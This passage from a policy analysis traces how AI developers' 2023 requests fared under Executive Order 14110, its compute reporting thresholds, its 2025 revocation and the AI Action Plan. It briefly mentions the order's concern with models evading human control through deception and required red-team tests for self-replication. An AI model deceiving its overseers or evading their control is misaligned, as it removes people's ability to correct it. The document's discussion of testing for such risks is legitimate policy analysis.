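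In June OpenAI repeated both requests in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, had asked how to hold AI companies accountable. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. It suggested that developers might be required to disclose large training runs, and that the government could also license the companies that supply computing power. It called its own "unique scale of computing resources" a promising basis for extra duties, but again gave no number.

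Microsoft went further nine days after the hearing, when its president, Brad Smith, introduced a blueprint, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023). The company wanted a new agency and licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them, as Fortune (2023) reported. It also wanted a "know your customer" rule like the one banks follow. In September, Smith used Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) to endorse the licensing regime that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed. Microsoft owned many such data centres, so part of this request would have burdened its own business. It was also OpenAI's largest investor, so the two companies' requests were hardly independent.

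Anthropic made a narrower request in *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, its response to the NTIA. Developers would report large training runs to their government through a confidential registry before starting them, and would describe the hardware, the expected finishing date and their safety plans. Google told the NTIA that it preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors, with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. It did not want a "Department of AI".

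Meta mostly defended open weights. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, it argued that publishing a model makes it safer because outsiders can find and fix its faults. xAI announced its founding the same month, too late to meet the NTIA's deadline.

### What section 4.2 required

Biden signed Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after most of the developers made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Its reporting duties are in section 4.2 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023), which gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct production for national defence and demand information from companies.

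The reporting requirement applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models that met this definition were covered even if they had safeguards.

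A company in this group had to keep the government informed about:

1. its current and planned training, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
3. the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them.

NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication. Altman had raised versions of three of these topics in his May testimony. The overlap is weak evidence that his testimony shaped the list, because AI safety researchers were already worried about all of these topics. OpenAI had also let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether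 GPT-4 could act autonomously before the model's release.

Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government what they were doing and what they had found, but not to pass a test or wait for approval before training or releasing a model. Wilfully refusing to report was a crime under the Defense Production Act, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine was trivial for any company in this group, though the prison term may have concerned its executives.

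### The thresholds

Officials cannot easily tell before a model is trained whether it will have dangerous abilities. The order therefore told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for which models companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Until those conditions were set, the Secretary was to use provisional thresholds, including 10^26 arithmetic operations for training a model.

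| What the threshold covered | Provisional threshold | Who had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer |
| A model that learns mainly from biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations in training | The developer |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Anyone who acquired, built or held it |
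| A foreign customer's training run in the cloud | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of that size | The cloud provider, once a rule existed |

Under the order's reporting thresholds, the government would learn of a cluster before its owner could finish training a reportable model on it. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real training might achieve a third of the maximum, so the run would take about five weeks.

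The order set its cluster threshold in "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their size, so whether a cluster met it could depend on which operations were counted. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and twice as many with 8-bit whole numbers. In September 2024, xAI's new data centre in Memphis had about 100,000 H100s, which put it just under the threshold if 16-bit operations were counted and at about double the threshold if 8-bit operations were.

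The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, because models of proteins or DNA are much smaller than chatbots and may still help someone design a pathogen. This threshold fit poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required training on "broad data" and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model that learns only from proteins doesn't learn from broad data, and it may have fewer parameters than that.

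The duties on cloud providers had a different legal basis, a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Biden explained them to Congress in a message published in *House Document 118-75*. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers check each customer's name, address, means of payment and IP address, and the department could exempt those with good security practices. The rules would resemble Microsoft's "know your customer" request but cover only foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office.

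### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, Mehra (2025) argued that the president had exceeded his powers. The Defense Production Act lets him collect information only to administer the Act itself or to study the industrial base that supports national defence. Presidents had used the Act to secure physical goods, from minerals in the Korean War to ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic, but AI was not in short supply. She concluded that the reports would mostly help officials prepare future regulation, which Congress had not authorised. She expected courts to look for a concrete link between the reports and national defence.

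Part of Mehra's case relies on the wrong passages. Her evidence that the reports were meant to address broad social harms and the labelling of AI content comes from the order's opening statements of purpose, which cover the whole document. Section 4.2 itself covers weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, and the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Mehra herself thought courts would probably accept an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 was already fairly close to that, although it also covered dangers that involved no foreign adversary. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

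### Where 10^26 came from

Section 4.2 gives no reason for the figure of 10^26 operations. No developer had named it in the requests of May and June 2023, but it appeared that July in a paper by Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and possibly licences. An appendix on how a law might define the models it covers described one simple approach, which was to include any foundation model that used more than some amount of computation, for example 10^26 operations.

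The order used the same number, 10^26 operations, less than four months later. Officials may well have taken it from the paper, but they could also have reached it independently. GPT-4, the largest model known when Biden signed the order, had probably taken about 2×10^25 operations to train. The next power of ten is 10^26, so anyone who wanted a round number just above every existing model would have chosen it. The European Union wanted to cover the largest existing models and chose 10^25 for its AI Act a few weeks later.

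To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the paper supplied the number. If a match was 80% likely with the paper's influence and 40% likely without it, seeing the match raises that estimate to one in three, which is still far from proof.

The paper is also not quite a developer's request, because its lead author worked at a research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and company staff were a minority of the authors. But OpenAI published the paper on its website, and a month earlier it had asked the NTIA for a measure based on computing scale. Most likely, OpenAI asked for the type of threshold, its employees helped publicize an example number, and officials chose the final figure for reasons they did not give in the order.

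### Which models crossed the threshold

Anyone can estimate the computation used to train a model if its developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4×10^23 operations. The reporting threshold was about 120 times that amount.

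OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had mostly stopped publishing these details by 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates them from clues such as hardware and training time.

| Model | Release | Training operations (approximate) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 8×10^23 | 0.8% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 4×10^24 | 4% |
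| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | 7×10^24 | 7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 20% |
| *Order 14110* | *October 2023* | | |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5×10^25 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 4×10^25 | 40% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3 to 5×10^26 | 300–500% |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but GPT-4 would reach the threshold only if its estimate were five times too low. So the order covered no model on the market when Biden signed it.

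Grok 3 was the first released model that Epoch placed above 10^26 operations, and it came out four weeks after Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty still applied to some work before the revocation, because it also covered planned and current training. xAI must have done most of the work on Grok 3 while the order was in force, and other companies were planning runs of similar size.

The biological threshold affected different companies. By Epoch's estimates, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used about six times the limit before Biden signed the order. The first publicly known American model above any of the order's thresholds was ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024 by EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers. Training it took about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological limit.

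### The proposal for quarterly reports

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed companies that year but did not publish their answers.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter if they had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, held a cluster above the capacity limit, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send them questions about training, security and red-team results, which they would have 30 days to answer. The proposal kept the order's general threshold for models but raised the network speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau expected that no more than about 15 companies would have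 to report.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks later, and the department had not issued a final rule when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to finish the rule.

### The requests, coded

The table classifies the main requests of 2023 using the four outcome codes. When Trump revoked the order, every measure listed as granted or partly granted lost its basis in it.

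| Request | Who asked | What Order 14110 did | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agency to license the most capable models | OpenAI, Microsoft | Created neither an agency nor a licence | Refused |
| Registration or disclosure of large training runs | OpenAI, Anthropic | Required reports on current and planned training | Granted |
| Compulsory tests before release, with independent audits | OpenAI | Required companies to report their own test results | Partly granted |
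| Computation as a measure of who is covered | OpenAI | Used it, provisionally | Granted |
| Licences for data centres and checks on cloud customers | Microsoft; OpenAI suggested licensing computing providers | Required reports on large clusters; told Commerce to propose checks on foreign customers | Partly granted |
| NIST and existing regulators instead of an AI department | Google | Gave NIST the guidance and sector agencies the risk assessments | Granted |
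| No limits on open weights | Meta | Ordered a public consultation and a report | Granted |

In the first row, "refused" means that Altman and Smith asked Congress for licensing and Congress passed no such law. Biden could not have created a licence without one, because the Defense Production Act let him demand information but not approve models. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether his officials liked the idea. The Trump administration has also stopped short of licences. Its Order 14409 of 2026 expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence or prior approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

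Biden's order left Meta's request on open weights undecided. It required the NTIA to ask the public about the risks and benefits of open weights and then advise the president. In July 2024, the NTIA recommended monitoring open weights but not restricting them. Meta would still have had to report any model above the threshold, whether or not it published the weights.

The government granted four of the seven requests (57%). The first row combines three refused requests, for the agency, the licence and the power to revoke it, and counting them separately would lower the share to 44%. Two of the four granted requests, Google's and Meta's, were mainly for the government not to do something, which is easier to grant. Anthropic's registry is the distinctive proposal that most closely matches a binding duty. But OpenAI had also suggested disclosure, so officials could have got the idea from either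 company, the July paper, or their own lawyers, who knew what the Defense Production Act allowed.

The order also contained measures that no developer was on record requesting. These included the separate biological threshold and an instruction to address the risk that dominant firms would use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors. Several of the developers were the most likely targets of that instruction.

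### Did the order protect the incumbents?

The entrenchment critique applies well to the licence that OpenAI and Microsoft requested. A company would need the agency's approval to build a new model, and the agency would probably depend on the largest companies for expertise, a danger Mehra saw in AI regulation generally. Altman's promise to spare small companies does not fully answer her concern, because a small company that succeeds will eventually want to train a large model.

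The reporting duty is much harder to describe as a barrier. Training a model with 10^26 operations at a third of the hardware's maximum speed takes about 83 million H100 hours, which would cost about $167 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Even if the reports cost $1 million to prepare, they would add only 0.6% to the bill, so a start-up that could afford to train the model could also afford the reports. Start-ups below the threshold did not have to report anything, while the developers with the largest budgets had to disclose their training plans and security measures. The biological threshold is the exception, because a start-up might be able to afford to train a protein model above it.

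Critics can reply that reporting duties tend to grow. The order required the Commerce Secretary to keep updating the thresholds, so a later secretary could have lowered them without asking Congress. Even an unchanged threshold would have covered more companies as chips improved and training got cheaper. NIST's guidance on red-team tests could in practice have become mandatory. Officials who receive quarterly reports soon have a list of companies to license and staff who want a larger role. The 2024 proposal is some evidence for this, because it would have turned an instruction in an order into a permanent schedule with deadlines.

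That proposal also shows that the growth was limited. After a year of experience, the bureau proposed keeping the general threshold at 10^26 operations and narrowing the definition of a cluster. The power to update the thresholds could also have been used to raise them, and Altman had told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to move in either direction over time. Licensing would still have needed an Act of Congress, and the order was revoked before any released model had passed the general threshold. Nothing the government did before January 2025 brought licensing much closer, though it was reasonable in 2023 to fear that reporting would lead to it.

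OpenAI had stopped asking for licensing by May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate and told lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from 2023. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep out rivals, it would have had more reason to want it in 2025, when it had more revenue to protect and more competitors. One explanation is that the 2023 request was sincere and the company changed its mind. Another is that the request carried little risk while Congress was unlikely to pass a licensing law, and earned goodwill that OpenAI no longer needed once the Senate had stopped worrying about safety. The second explanation fits the minimising critique better than the entrenchment critique, but the public record does not rule out either one.

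## The revocation of January 2025: who had asked for it

Trump promised to revoke Biden's order more than a year before he did. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he said he would "cancel" it on his first day back in office and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). The developers had hardly mentioned censorship in their requests that year.

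Republicans put the promise to revoke the order in their platform on 8 July 2024. By then they had added an economic complaint, calling the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", as TIME reported.

### Investors, trade groups and lawyers

The order's most vocal opponents in the technology industry were investors and people who built on open models. The week Biden signed it, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called it "a clear case of regulatory capture" in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, published in Hardcore Software. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were among the signers of an open letter to Biden that argued the order threatened open-source software.

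On 14 December 2023 Horowitz announced that his firm would fund political candidates for the first time. In *Politics and the Future* (2023), he wrote that AI should obey existing law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are arithmetic operations, which the order used to set its compute threshold. He accused the largest technology companies of wanting regulatory capture to preserve their monopolies. Two months later he told Axios (2024) that the threshold was too difficult to enforce, and he blamed his own side ("Shame on us") for staying out of the first round of the debate.

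Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on 16 July 2024. Andreessen said Biden's officials were about to create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies allowed to run the largest computers, as Hetzner reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). He exaggerated the effect of Biden's order, which required only reports, and only from companies far larger than most of the start-ups his firm invested in.

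The endorsement came eight days after the platform, so it cannot have caused the promise, though it may have been a reward for it. A little earlier, in June, Trump said that the "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. But he had made the promise six months before that, and the donors had other reasons to support him, including taxes and cryptocurrency.

The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, gave the clearest support for repeal from organised business. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, told TIME that repeal "would be good for Americans and innovators" and that over-regulation risked handing the technological lead to competitors such as China.

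Other business groups asked only for lighter reporting requirements. When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association offered its advice to "support such efforts". CCIA (2024) wanted reports once or twice a year, 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for annual reports. CCIA called the department's estimate that each company would spend an average of 333 hours a year on the reports a vast underestimate. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the reports.

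### The legal case was narrower than the repeal

In February 2024, 20 state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the reporting duty lacked legal authority. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, took up their argument at a House hearing the next month. Her prepared remarks, in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024), were fairly restrained, but at the hearing she called this use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly, illegal", according to the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing record.

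Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours rapid technological development, made the fullest version of the case at the hearing. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the Act exists to spur production for national defence, whereas reports produce nothing the military can use. He also argued that the power to make laws belongs to Congress, which was already considering many AI bills, and that the Act is an emergency power, while the order described no emergency and imposed "ongoing" duties.

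His point about production is the strongest, because the government had to connect the reports to something the Act covers. The emergency argument is weaker because, as Mehra notes, the Act is also meant to meet defence needs "during peacetime".

Trump revoked the whole order, but neither Chilson nor Mehra made a legal case against all of it. Chilson counted 136 tasks in the order and accepted that the president had the authority for many of them, especially those concerning the government's own use of AI. Mehra, writing in the month of the revocation, proposed a modified order tied to foreign threats. It could have required developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks by adversaries. In one respect, that was a heavier duty than the reporting she objected to.

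### The developers' silence

A short search found no public statement in which any of the six developers asked for repeal, or defended the order after Trump promised to revoke it. The search was far from exhaustive and could have missed a statement in an interview, a newsletter or the comments on the proposed reporting rule.

News reports from the week of the revocation differ on what the companies wanted. The Star's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025) reported that the largest model developers had supported the order and smaller entrepreneurs had opposed it. But the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch* described Silicon Valley companies as opponents of the order who were probably pleased by its revocation. The two accounts are consistent if the second is mainly about investors and start-ups.

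LeCun is the closest thing to an exception. He had accused Altman and others of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture" through their lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden's AI executive order slams small entities*. He was a senior employee of Meta, which depended on open weights, but his signing a letter does not mean that Meta requested what it contained.

NetChoice's support for the repeal is harder to dismiss because Google and Meta help to fund the group. A large member can let its association say what it would rather not say itself, but it can also simply fail to stop the association from speaking. Without a record of who decided NetChoice's position, the repeal counts as "unrequested" under the outcome codes, though this is less certain for Google and Meta than for OpenAI and Anthropic.

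Among the heads of AI developers, Elon Musk had the best access to Trump. He had also called for a moratorium on advanced AI development in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), so one cannot infer from his views on regulation what he may have advised.

### What revocation did in law

Order 14148, Trump's revocation order, cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order, which was item (ggg), the 59th on the list. The revocation ended the president's instructions to agencies and the reporting duty that depended on them. It did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done in response, because a final rule stays in force until an agency changes it by the proper procedure.

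Three days later Order 14179 dealt with what remained. Its text appears in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. Section 5 set out a review in three steps:

1. The president's science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto would examine everything agencies had done under Biden's order.
2. They would identify any action that conflicted with a new policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", or might stand in its way.
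3. Agencies would suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they would grant every available exemption until they had finished.

The test was so loose that the reviewers could have applied it to almost anything. The order named only two documents for revision, both White House budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI. Sacks, the special adviser, had been one of the investors backing Trump's campaign, so a member of the group that had complained most about the revoked order helped decide what would survive the review.

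| Part of Biden's policy | Legal basis | What happened after 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and clusters | Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act | Ended at once |
| Quarterly reporting rule | A proposal under the same order and Act | Lost the order behind it before it bound anyone |
| Budget-office memos on agencies' AI | Order 14110 | Remained until the office revised them, with a deadline of 60 days |
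| Rule applying non-discrimination law to AI in health programmes | A final agency rule | Remained until the health department changed it |
| The AI Safety Institute and its testing | The Commerce Department's own organisation | Remained; renamed CAISI in June 2025 |
| Order 14141 on data centres, January 2025 | A separate Biden order | Remained until 23 July 2025 |

The reporting duty mattered most to developers, and it ended immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The Commerce Department kept its older power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act. The abandoned rule would only have amended the existing regulations on those surveys, so a later president could restore the duty without a new law.

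Voluntary arrangements continued. Most leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety-testing information with governments, so TIME expected the repeal to have little immediate effect on national security. NIST continued its standards work. Trump's order also kept Biden's legal definition of AI, which Chilson had criticised as broad enough to cover financial software from the 1980s.

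Biden's data-centre order, Order 14141, lasted six months, and its revocation matches a trade group's request more closely than any other. NetChoice called the order a "welcome change" in January, although it disliked the conditions attached. In March it asked the administration to "rescind and replace" the order, objecting to its wage and environmental requirements. Trump rescinded and replaced it with a single order in July. Because NetChoice had named the exact document, this is better evidence of influence than a shared wish for less regulation, but officials were already removing Biden's policies and had little need for a trade group to point this one out.

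### From licences to "sensible regulation"

By the spring of 2025 the developers were asking for different things. Altman told senators in May that staying ahead of China would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune. Microsoft had wanted a new agency and licences for models and data centres, but now asked for faster permits, a stronger electricity grid and support for NIST, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*. Google wanted the government to rely on existing regulations, much as it had in 2023, and to pre-empt state AI laws.

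Some of the difference comes from the questions. In 2023 the NTIA asked how to hold AI companies accountable, and in 2025 the White House asked how to keep America ahead. Even a company whose opinions had not changed would have stressed different ones in each answer. That can explain why Microsoft wrote more about permits, but it does not adequately explain why the company left out licences, which it had presented two years earlier as central to governing AI.

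The developers may have changed their minds because Chinese laboratories were catching up. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how far ahead America was, Altman answered "not a huge amount of time". If American companies have only a short lead, a licensing requirement that delays them does the country more harm. But Altman had wanted licences for future, more powerful models, and two years of progress had brought those closer. If he had sincerely changed his mind, he would have needed to explain why the danger he described in 2023 no longer justified licensing, and his request for rules that do not slow companies down does not explain this.

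They may also have adapted to the new administration. Trump had condemned Biden's order, and a company seeking permits and contracts had little to gain by praising it. The timing fits this explanation, but the change had started before the election. Much of the industry fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Biden's officials were still writing the reporting rule.

The remaining possibility is that their support was never firm, as the hedges in OpenAI's 2023 requests suggest. OpenAI had six months between the Republican platform and the inauguration to say that the reporting duty, which it had suggested itself, was worth keeping, and did not. Fear of offending a likely president could also explain the silence, but a company that keeps quiet for that reason does not value the rule very highly.

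No single explanation fits all the companies. Google barely changed its position. Anthropic was still asking for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models in July 2026, so its support for some form of oversight outlasted the change of government. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their positions the most. They most likely supported licensing while it was popular and had little downside for them, and dropped it once neither was true.

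### What the repeal means for each critique

If the order had protected large developers from competition, they should have fought to keep it, but its public defenders were mostly people who distrusted those companies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told TIME that scrapping it would "feel like going back to ground zero". The claim that the order entrenched large developers therefore explains the repeal badly. The claim did help bring the repeal about, because investors in smaller companies used it to argue for removing a rule that barely affected them.

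The race critique fits the people who wanted repeal better than it fits the developers. Szabo, Mace and Andreessen all warned that regulation would help China. The developers also benefited from that argument, and by 2025 Altman was making it himself, but other people had made it during the campaign.

The important fact for the minimising critique is that developers lost a duty with criminal penalties and kept promises they could interpret for themselves. In June 2026, Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Even that was delayed. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had called off a signing planned for May hours beforehand, after objections from a top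 adviser and some technology executives. NetChoice, which recalled celebrating the 2025 revocation, worried that future presidents would not keep the new system voluntary.

The official-agenda explanation fits best. Trump announced the policy 13 months in advance, gave his own reason for it, and went further than the lawyers and most business groups had asked. He may still have borrowed arguments from the investors. At the Iowa rally he talked about censorship, but the White House fact sheet of January 2025, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership*, stressed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and stifled innovation, as the investors had since late 2023. The investors probably affected how Trump justified the repeal more than whether it happened.

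## The AI Action Plan, request by request

The developers said little about the repeal of Biden's order, but at least five of the six wrote to the White House about the plan that followed. Their letters date from March 2025, four months before the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), so readers can compare the requests with the policy.

The premise of the 28-page plan is that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and will win by removing rules, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI to allies. The White House set out 30 goals and more than 90 recommended actions, most of them assigned to specific agencies.

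### Recommendations and duties

Order 14179 had called for the plan, but the plan is not an order, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out. The plan's stated aim is to "articulate policy recommendations", which vary in strength. It recommends that agencies "establish" some things but only "consider" or "explore" others, and an agency that explores an idea and then rejects it has still followed the plan.

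The plan's strictest recommendation was to require every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". By contrast, it proposed security testing "in partnership" with AI developers. This difference fits the minimising critique. A simpler explanation is that the government can attach conditions to research grants, which most developers do not depend on, though it can also attach conditions to its contracts with developers. The plan did so, but to keep "ideological bias" out of the models that agencies buy.

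### Twelve requests beside the plan's text

OpenAI (2025) sent the White House 15 pages, the maximum allowed, on 13 March, a week after Anthropic (2025) sent ten. This section quotes the Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon letters as they appear in Dinesh's study of the companies' comments and in the Harvard study by Carvão and colleagues. Amazon is not one of the six developers, but both studies include its letter.

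The codes describe the plan as published, so a request counts as granted if the White House recommended it, even if no agency had yet acted. The table leaves out chip exports because the developers disagreed about them.

| Subject | Who asked | The request | The plan | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Federal pre-emption | "limit funding" to states whose AI rules may hinder its use | Partly granted |
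| Environmental review | OpenAI | "categorical exclusions", such as a national security waiver | "Establish new Categorical Exclusions" for data centres | Granted |
| Building on wetlands | Meta | "Nationwide Permit for Data Center Uses" | "Explore the need for" such a permit | Partly granted |
| Federal land | Anthropic | "leverage federal real estate" for power plants and data centres | "Make Federal lands available" for both | Granted |
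| Power supply | Anthropic | 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 | No target | Refused |
| Copyright | OpenAI, Google | Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | No mention | Refused |
| Open models | Meta, OpenAI; also IBM | Support for open models | "create a supportive environment for open models" | Granted |
| AI for federal staff | Anthropic | AI in every task where staff process text, images, audio or video | "Mandate" access for all staff whose work could benefit | Granted |
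| Federal purchasing | OpenAI | Faster security approval and quicker contracts | A shared "AI procurement toolbox" | Partly granted |
| Government testing | Anthropic, Amazon | Keep the AI Safety Institute and develop security evaluations | The institute, renamed CAISI, evaluates models with developers | Granted |
| Effects on jobs | Anthropic | New questions about AI in Census Bureau surveys | Study the effects with data that agencies "already collect" | Partly granted |
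| Disclosure by developers | Anthropic | Encourage "a common standard of information disclosure" | No mention | Refused |

The White House granted five of the twelve requests (42%) and partly granted four, so the plan did not simply copy the developers' wishes. Because these are the most specific or most disputed requests in the letters, 42% is not a fair success rate for any one company.

### Permits, land and power

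The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including permits and leases, before making them. A categorical exclusion exempts a type of project from detailed study because such projects normally do little harm. OpenAI wanted "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits and suggested new exclusions as one way to speed up permitting. The plan also includes categorical exclusions, which Dinesh treats as a sign that officials borrowed from the companies.

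The White House's recommendation matches OpenAI's request less closely than it appears to. OpenAI's example of an exclusion was a national security waiver, which would excuse a project for strategic reasons however much harm it did. The White House kept the ordinary legal test, recommending exclusions only for work that normally has no significant effect. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, came closer. It noted that a 2023 law lets agencies adopt each other's exclusions and advised them to do so, as the White House later did. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, and his officials had already revised NEPA rules at almost every relevant agency.

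Two quite different organisations, OpenAI and the Institute for Progress, also asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to move data centres to the front of the queue for gas turbines and transformers. This request was much less common, and the White House left it out of the plan.

Meta's request is better evidence of influence. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires builders to get a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers before filling in streams or wetlands. Meta asked for a nationwide permit, which approves a whole category of projects at once, to cover data centres. The White House told agencies to explore the idea and said any such permit should apply to sites as large as a modern data centre and should not require builders to notify the Corps before starting work. In PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations*, WIRED reporter Molly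 Taft called this part of the companies' letters "a very specific ask".

An official who only wanted more data centres would probably not have thought of a Section 404 permit without notification. The permit is the closest real case to the invented 137-megawatt threshold. But Meta may not have been the only source of the idea. Trade groups and construction companies also know this part of the law, and Dinesh compared the plan only with large AI companies' letters.

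The White House did not adopt Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target, but it took up much of the company's plan for reaching it. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts, so its target was equivalent to ten such clusters, with some of the power going to run models for customers. It asked for faster permits and transmission lines, federal money and federal land. The White House also wanted to keep old power plants open and connect new ones faster, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" Officials may have avoided a target with a date partly because critics could have used it to measure failure.

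The plan's inclusion of federal land is weak evidence that Anthropic had any effect, because Biden's data-centre order had already offered federal sites to AI companies in January 2025. Shortly before the plan appeared, Anthropic published a more detailed report on infrastructure, asking the government to lease Defense and Energy Department land and to do one broad NEPA review for many data centres. According to the report, China had added over 400 gigawatts of power to its grid in a year and the United States only several dozen.

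### Open models

The White House recommended "a supportive environment for open models" but left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. The concrete measures were modest and included a better market for renting computing power, more resources for the National AI Research Resource (a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to computing), and meetings to encourage small businesses to use open models.

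Meta and OpenAI both discussed open models in their letters. Meta made the subject the first and longest part of its letter. OpenAI gave it only a few sentences, in which it called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice", said the country needs both, and added that ready access to open models abroad would strengthen America's advantage. Dinesh concludes that Meta probably had a heavy influence on this part of the plan because "no other top AI company even discussed this issue". He is right that Meta cared more about the subject than OpenAI did, but wrong that Meta was the only one to discuss it.

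IBM, which is not in Dinesh's sample, argued that open weights let more people find and fix a model's faults, and warned that restricting them would slow America down in the AI race. According to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), many companies and research bodies asked for support for open models. The Institute for Progress wanted the National AI Research Resource to host American open models for free, which is closer to the plan's measures than Meta's broad appeals are.

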